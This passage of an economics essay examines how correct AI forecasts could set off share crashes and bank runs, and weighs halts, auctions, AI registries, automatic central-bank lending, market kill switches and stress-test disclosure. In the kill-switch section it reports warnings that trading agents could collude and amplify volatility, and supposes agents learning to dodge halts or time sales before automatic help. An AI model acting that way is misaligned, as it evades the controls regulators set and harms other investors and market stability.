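The drift-burst test would do better. If the fall is perfectly steady and trading was quiet beforehand, the test's statistic passes the threshold of 4 after about 17 seconds, when the price is £96.60, which is 18 seconds before the 7% halt. A real sale would be less steady, which would delay the alarm. The V-statistic needs prices from after the low, and the version that flagged the crash of 6 May 2010 used 17 minutes of those prices.

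The table below compares seven tools across the three triggers. The second column uses times from the example, or from past episodes for banks and funds. The last column gives evidence from real markets. The three columns between them are inference, because nobody has tested any of these tools on a crash known to have started with a correct AI forecast.

| Tool | When it goes off | Forecast of value | Forecast of trades | Self-fulfilling forecast | Evidence on the tool |
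|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow signal (VPIN) | Barely moves in a one-minute sale | Little help | Little help | Little help | Weak in tests on futures and Spanish shares |
| Drift-burst test | After about 17 seconds | Cannot tell the £8 from the £4 | Could alert buyers | Could alert buyers | Finds past bursts, most of which partly reversed |
| V-statistic | About 17 minutes after the low | Shows the overshoot, too late to stop it | Same | Goes off only if the price recovers | Separated May 2010 from March 2020 |
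| Payment monitor (banks) | During the day, as money leaves | Gives supervisors time to prepare to close the bank | Shows that large withdrawals have begun | Gives the central bank time to lend | Identified the runs of March 2023 afterwards |
| Halt after a price fall | After 35 seconds | Delays the last £1 of the justified fall, may prevent the overshoot | Helps if buyers come | Helps if people can check the facts | Mixed, with some signs of a magnet effect |
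| Short auction after a volatile move | After 15 seconds | Same, and fewer buyers overpay | Gathers buyers for the forced sale | Helps if people can check the facts | Calmer prices afterwards, but wider gaps between buying and selling prices |
| Suspension of withdrawals | After a set share of the money has gone | Avoids hurried sales, but people still want to leave | A fund that stops paying out need not sell | Removes the reason to run if people believe in it | Optional gates seem to have sped up withdrawals in March 2020 |

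The drift-burst test, the halt and the auction all react in time, but only to the price, which looks the same under all three triggers during the first minute. To tell the triggers apart, someone needs to know what the asset is worth or who has to sell it.

For a forecast of trades, the forced seller can supply that information. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991), Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer study traders who announce their orders in advance. An announcement can attract buyers, because they learn from it that the seller needs cash and has no bad news about the asset. But predatory traders can use it to sell first. An auction at a fixed time reduces that risk, because everyone trades at a single price and predatory traders cannot sell at the old one.

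### Should anyone stop a justified fall?

The investors who lost money in the example did so because the price was too high when they bought, so for them it fell too slowly. A halt that keeps an outdated price in place also misleads everyone who relies on that price, including lenders deciding how much collateral to ask for. If the correct forecast had been £80, the 7% halt would have stopped trading with the price £13 too high. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that people at an SEC meeting raised a similar concern about proposed price limits for round-the-clock trading, saying the limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values.

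A pause that comes early enough also reduces the reward for research. The funds in the example gain £19.5 million with the auction at 3%, compared with £24 million with no pause. Forecasts cost money to produce, so if exchanges always paused trading early enough to eliminate the whole gain, fewer people would pay for research and prices would be wrong more often.

*The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (Charles Calomiris and Charles Kahn, 1991) makes the strongest case for letting a bank run happen. It assumes that a banker knows more than the depositors and may cheat them when the loans go bad. Because depositors can withdraw at any time, those who find out can close the bank before the banker takes the money.

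Suppose Anna and Ben's banker learns that the builder is failing. If the bank stays open, the banker will take most of what is left, and the depositors will get £50 between them next year. If they run and force the bank to sell the loan today, they will get £120, which is £70 more.

Somebody first has to check on the bank, which costs, say, £5. If the bank shared the £120 equally, Ben would get £60 whether or not he checked, so each would prefer to leave the work to the other. Because banks pay people in the order they arrive, Anna gets £100 and Ben gets £20 if she checks and withdraws before him. In Calomiris and Kahn's account, this rule rewards depositors for monitoring the bank.

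AI weakens this argument. If a model can check every bank at almost no cost, the first-come rule loses one of its main benefits, because depositors no longer need a reward for checking. The rule would still give them a reason to rush to withdraw before others do.

The reason to stop the fall is that the overshoot does damage, usually more to a bank's loans than to shares. Also, nobody can be sure in the first minute that the forecast is right. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House moved prices just as a true one would have.

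If a forecast is right only because others act on it, pausing trading does not delay price discovery. Suppose the share is worth £100 and the models predict a fall to £92 because each predicts that the others will sell. A pause that brings buyers back at £100 makes the forecast wrong and harms only the funds that sold early. If those funds sold 7 million shares at an average of £96.50 before a 7% fall triggered the halt, they lose about £24.5 million, which would teach them to be more careful with such forecasts.

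A short auction is therefore worth having for shares whatever the trigger, because a few minutes' delay does little harm when the forecast is right and could prevent a large loss when it is wrong. Banks are harder to protect this way. Buyers can read a forecast about a share in five minutes, but checking a bank's loans takes days or weeks, and customers need their money in the meantime.

### Tracking shared models and positions

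A supervisor who knew about the hundred funds in advance would not need to spot the crash as it happened. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) proposes an AI registry in which firms would document every AI system they use for critical work. It also proposes that supervisors have their own AI systems, which would communicate directly with those of firms and other authorities.

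The supervisor's system would query each firm's system about how it would respond to some event, add up the responses, send back the total and repeat the query. The Bank of England has done something like this with people, in an exercise on how firms react to one another in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann say AI could do it faster and in more than two rounds.

In the example, the first round would show the hundred funds planning to sell 12 million shares, enough to push the price to £88. Once they knew this, funds that could wait would refuse to sell below £92. The total would drop to 8 million in the second round, and the price would no longer overshoot. But funds that had borrowed might respond to the £88 by planning to sell more, and the last round could show a bigger price fall than the first. The exercise also forecasts trades, so a firm that learns the total knows how much selling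 to expect from its rivals.

A list of positions would be more useful than a list of models, because funds with different models would still sell together after a correct forecast. The useful comparison is between the 12 million shares the funds would sell and the 8 million that buyers would take before the price fell below £92.

Regulators have begun to collect some of this information. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a study of how authorities can monitor AI use and firms' reliance on a few suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025). Agencies are also using AI themselves to monitor exposures and communications, according to Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026).

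The FSB's main AI guidance, however, is for individual firms. Its June 2026 consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists 12 practices on matters such as governance, data, testing and human oversight. It warns that firms that rely on the same models or data could behave alike and add to herding. But when the FSB (2026) announced the consultation, it stressed that the practices are not an international standard and that it did not write them to deal with recent risks from the most advanced models.

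The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), that version added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, and the 12 practices are still voluntary. A fund in the example could follow all 12 and still join the sale, with good data, an accurate model and a person approving the order.

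Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, made this objection in its *Response to Consultation* before the final version came out. It argued that no single firm can see the risks that arise when many firms act alike, and asked the FSB to commit to monitoring models, data and suppliers across the whole system. It also pointed out that when American bank regulators revised their guidance on models in April 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents.

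Futures regulators are at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public panel for 28 October 2026 on whether its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

### Central-bank help that starts automatically

Danielsson and Uthemann's model suggests why speed could become a problem even if forecasts get no better. An investor who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. The strength of the system, θ, is the share of investors who must get out to cause a crisis. A fraction μ of investors use AI and always get out when they try, while people succeed only with probability p. A crisis happens when θ is below

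θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c is 40% of b and human investors who try to leave succeed half the time. The threshold is 20% if nobody uses AI, 30% if half of investors do and 40% if all do. A system that can survive the exit of 25% of its investors is therefore safe if nobody uses AI but suffers a run if half do. The slow exit of human investors had been protecting the system, because fewer of those who wanted to leave managed to. The threshold does not depend on how accurate the investors' private signals are.

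If a crisis can unfold in minutes, a central bank's committee may meet too late. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose facilities that provide money automatically once prices drop by a set amount. AI systems that know about such a facility would have no reason to adopt a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. Like Diamond and Dybvig's limit on withdrawals, the facility works best if it is never triggered.

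The trigger price is hard to choose. Suppose the central bank promises to buy any number of shares at £90 when the correct value is £92. (A real central bank would be more likely to do this with government bonds.) It buys the funds' last 2 million shares, the price recovers, and it makes £4 million. If the correct value is £85 instead, every informed shareholder wants to sell at £90, and the central bank loses £5 on each share it buys. A fixed trigger works well against a small repricing, a forced sale or a self-fulfilling forecast, but it subsidises people who correctly forecast a large fall.

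A central bank could limit the losses from a bank run by buying the bank's loans at their forecast value. Anna and Ben's bank owes them £200, and a correct forecast puts the builder's loan at £190. If the central bank pays £190 for the loan, the first depositor in the queue gets £100 and the second gets £90. They still have a reason to race, but only to avoid bearing the £10 loss, and the bank avoids losing an extra £70 in a rushed sale. This depends on the central bank knowing that the loan is worth £190. If it pays the original £240, taxpayers lose £50.

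Any promise of this kind also encourages people to take more risk. Funds that know the central bank will limit their losses can borrow more, which makes the next wave of forced selling larger. Lending at a high interest rate, or buying assets well below their usual value, would reduce the temptation but also let prices fall further before the help begins.

### A kill switch for the whole market

The Bank of England has been simulating how AI agents might herd. In April 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that this work showed it was not taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that autonomous trading agents could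 collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether regulators need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for research, along with whether developers could build public policy goals into trading agents' objectives.

A switch for "faulty" AI would not cover a crash set off by a correct forecast. If the funds' models are right about the £92, an official who examined them would find them working as intended. A rule that required proof of a malfunction would therefore keep the switch off during the whole fall, and without that requirement the switch would be an ordinary trading halt that applied to AI.

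A switch that stopped only AI programs could make the fall worse. Suppose these programs place half of the sell orders but two thirds of the buy orders. Switching them off leaves 6 million shares to sell but only a third of the usual buying, so the price falls £18 instead of £12. Korea's sidecar has a similar weakness, since it stops only trading programs.

A switch for a single firm is easier to defend. If one fund's agent places an order a thousand times too large, the firm or the exchange can stop it without affecting anyone else's trading. Such a switch would have helped with Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022, but it would not help when a hundred reasonable orders arrive together.

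Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that fixed rules will work against AI systems that learn to anticipate them. An agent that expects a halt in share trading can sell futures or move to a foreign exchange before the halt starts. Their own proposals have a similar weakness, because an agent could learn exactly when the automatic help begins and sell just before then.

Competition discourages funds from giving their agents goals that include the public interest. If one fund's agent holds back during a fall while the others sell, its investors lose money and may move to a rival. The goal would work better if every firm adopted it and software enforced it, like the commitments that helped some AI depositors in the FRAIL experiments. But an agreement among competing firms not to sell could look like price-fixing, and it would keep prices too high after a correct forecast.

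### When should a bad forecast come out?

Bank supervisors already have forecasts that could start a run. In a stress test, they calculate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession, then decide what to publish. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, analyzes when publishing the results helps.

In their model, each bank needs a certain amount of cash to avoid a costly shortfall and raises it by selling assets. Investors pay what they expect the assets to be worth, given what the regulator has disclosed. Suppose ten banks each need £100 million and none knows the value of its own assets. In a bad year the assets are worth £130 million at the strongest bank, £120 million at the next, and so on down to £40 million. In a good year each bank's assets are worth £20 million more.

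| What the regulator publishes | Banks that raise £100 million in a bad year | In a good year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Pass or fail | 7 | 10 |
| Each bank's exact result | 4 | 6 |

In the good year, assets are worth £105 million on average, so investors who know nothing about individual banks will pay any bank that much. Publishing exact results would reveal the four weakest banks, which could then no longer raise enough money. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that information can prevent people from sharing risk.

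In the bad year, the banks' assets are worth £85 million on average, and if the regulator publishes nothing, no bank can raise enough. If the regulator gives a pass mark to the seven strongest banks, those seven can raise enough, because their assets are worth exactly £100 million on average. Three of the seven would have failed if investors had seen the exact results. Investors who buy from all seven still get what they pay for on average.

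Strong banks that know their own value complicate this. A bank with assets worth £130 million may refuse to sell for £100 million, which lowers the average value of the assets the other banks are selling. Goldstein and Leitner find that the best policy can then use several grades, and sometimes gives a weaker bank a better grade than a stronger one.

A correct AI forecast of each bank's assets would cancel the effect of the pass mark. Investors would refuse to pay £100 million for assets worth £70 million, so only four banks would raise enough, just as if the regulator had published all its results. A regulator can keep its own results confidential, but it cannot stop others from working out similar results from published accounts. As such forecasts improve, regulators lose some control over what investors know.

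They can still choose whether to offer help at the same time. In May 2009 American regulators published stress-test results for the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. The Treasury had already promised capital to any bank that could not find it elsewhere, and nine of the ten did not need the Treasury's money. The banks' investors got bad news together with a reason not to run, although it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of the improving economy.

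A pass also has to be believable. European regulators passed Ireland's largest banks in their July 2010 stress tests, but by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Later passes therefore did less to help sound banks.

No comparable rule covers an AI company or research firm that forecasts a bank's failure. A rule could require the forecaster to tell the supervisor first and wait a few days before publishing. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly told the American government about weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them. Supervisors could use the time to check the bank and arrange a loan or a sale. But the delay gives insiders a chance to withdraw first, and uninsured depositors who stay because nobody told them would have a fair complaint. The wait also wouldn't help if a model gives the same answer privately to thousands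 of customers.

Another option is to require that forecasts be published after the market closes, which gives investors the evening to study them before an opening auction. This will work less well with overnight share trading, because investors can sell immediately, when few people are buying.

Forecasters could also publish separate probabilities that a bank's investment will fail and that the bank itself will fail. In the earlier example of a bank that pays early withdrawers $1.10, all depositors withdraw if the investment has a 70% chance of success. A model should then forecast a 30% chance that the investment fails but a close to 100% chance that the bank fails, because the second forecast includes the run. A supervisor who had both forecasts could see that most of the danger came from depositors' fear that others would withdraw, which a loan from the central bank could remove.

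The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide. When the investment has a 50% chance of success, the figures are 50% and close to 100%, yet depositors would be right to leave whatever the others did. Publishing only the first figure would not prevent a run either, because depositors who know the run threshold can work out the second.
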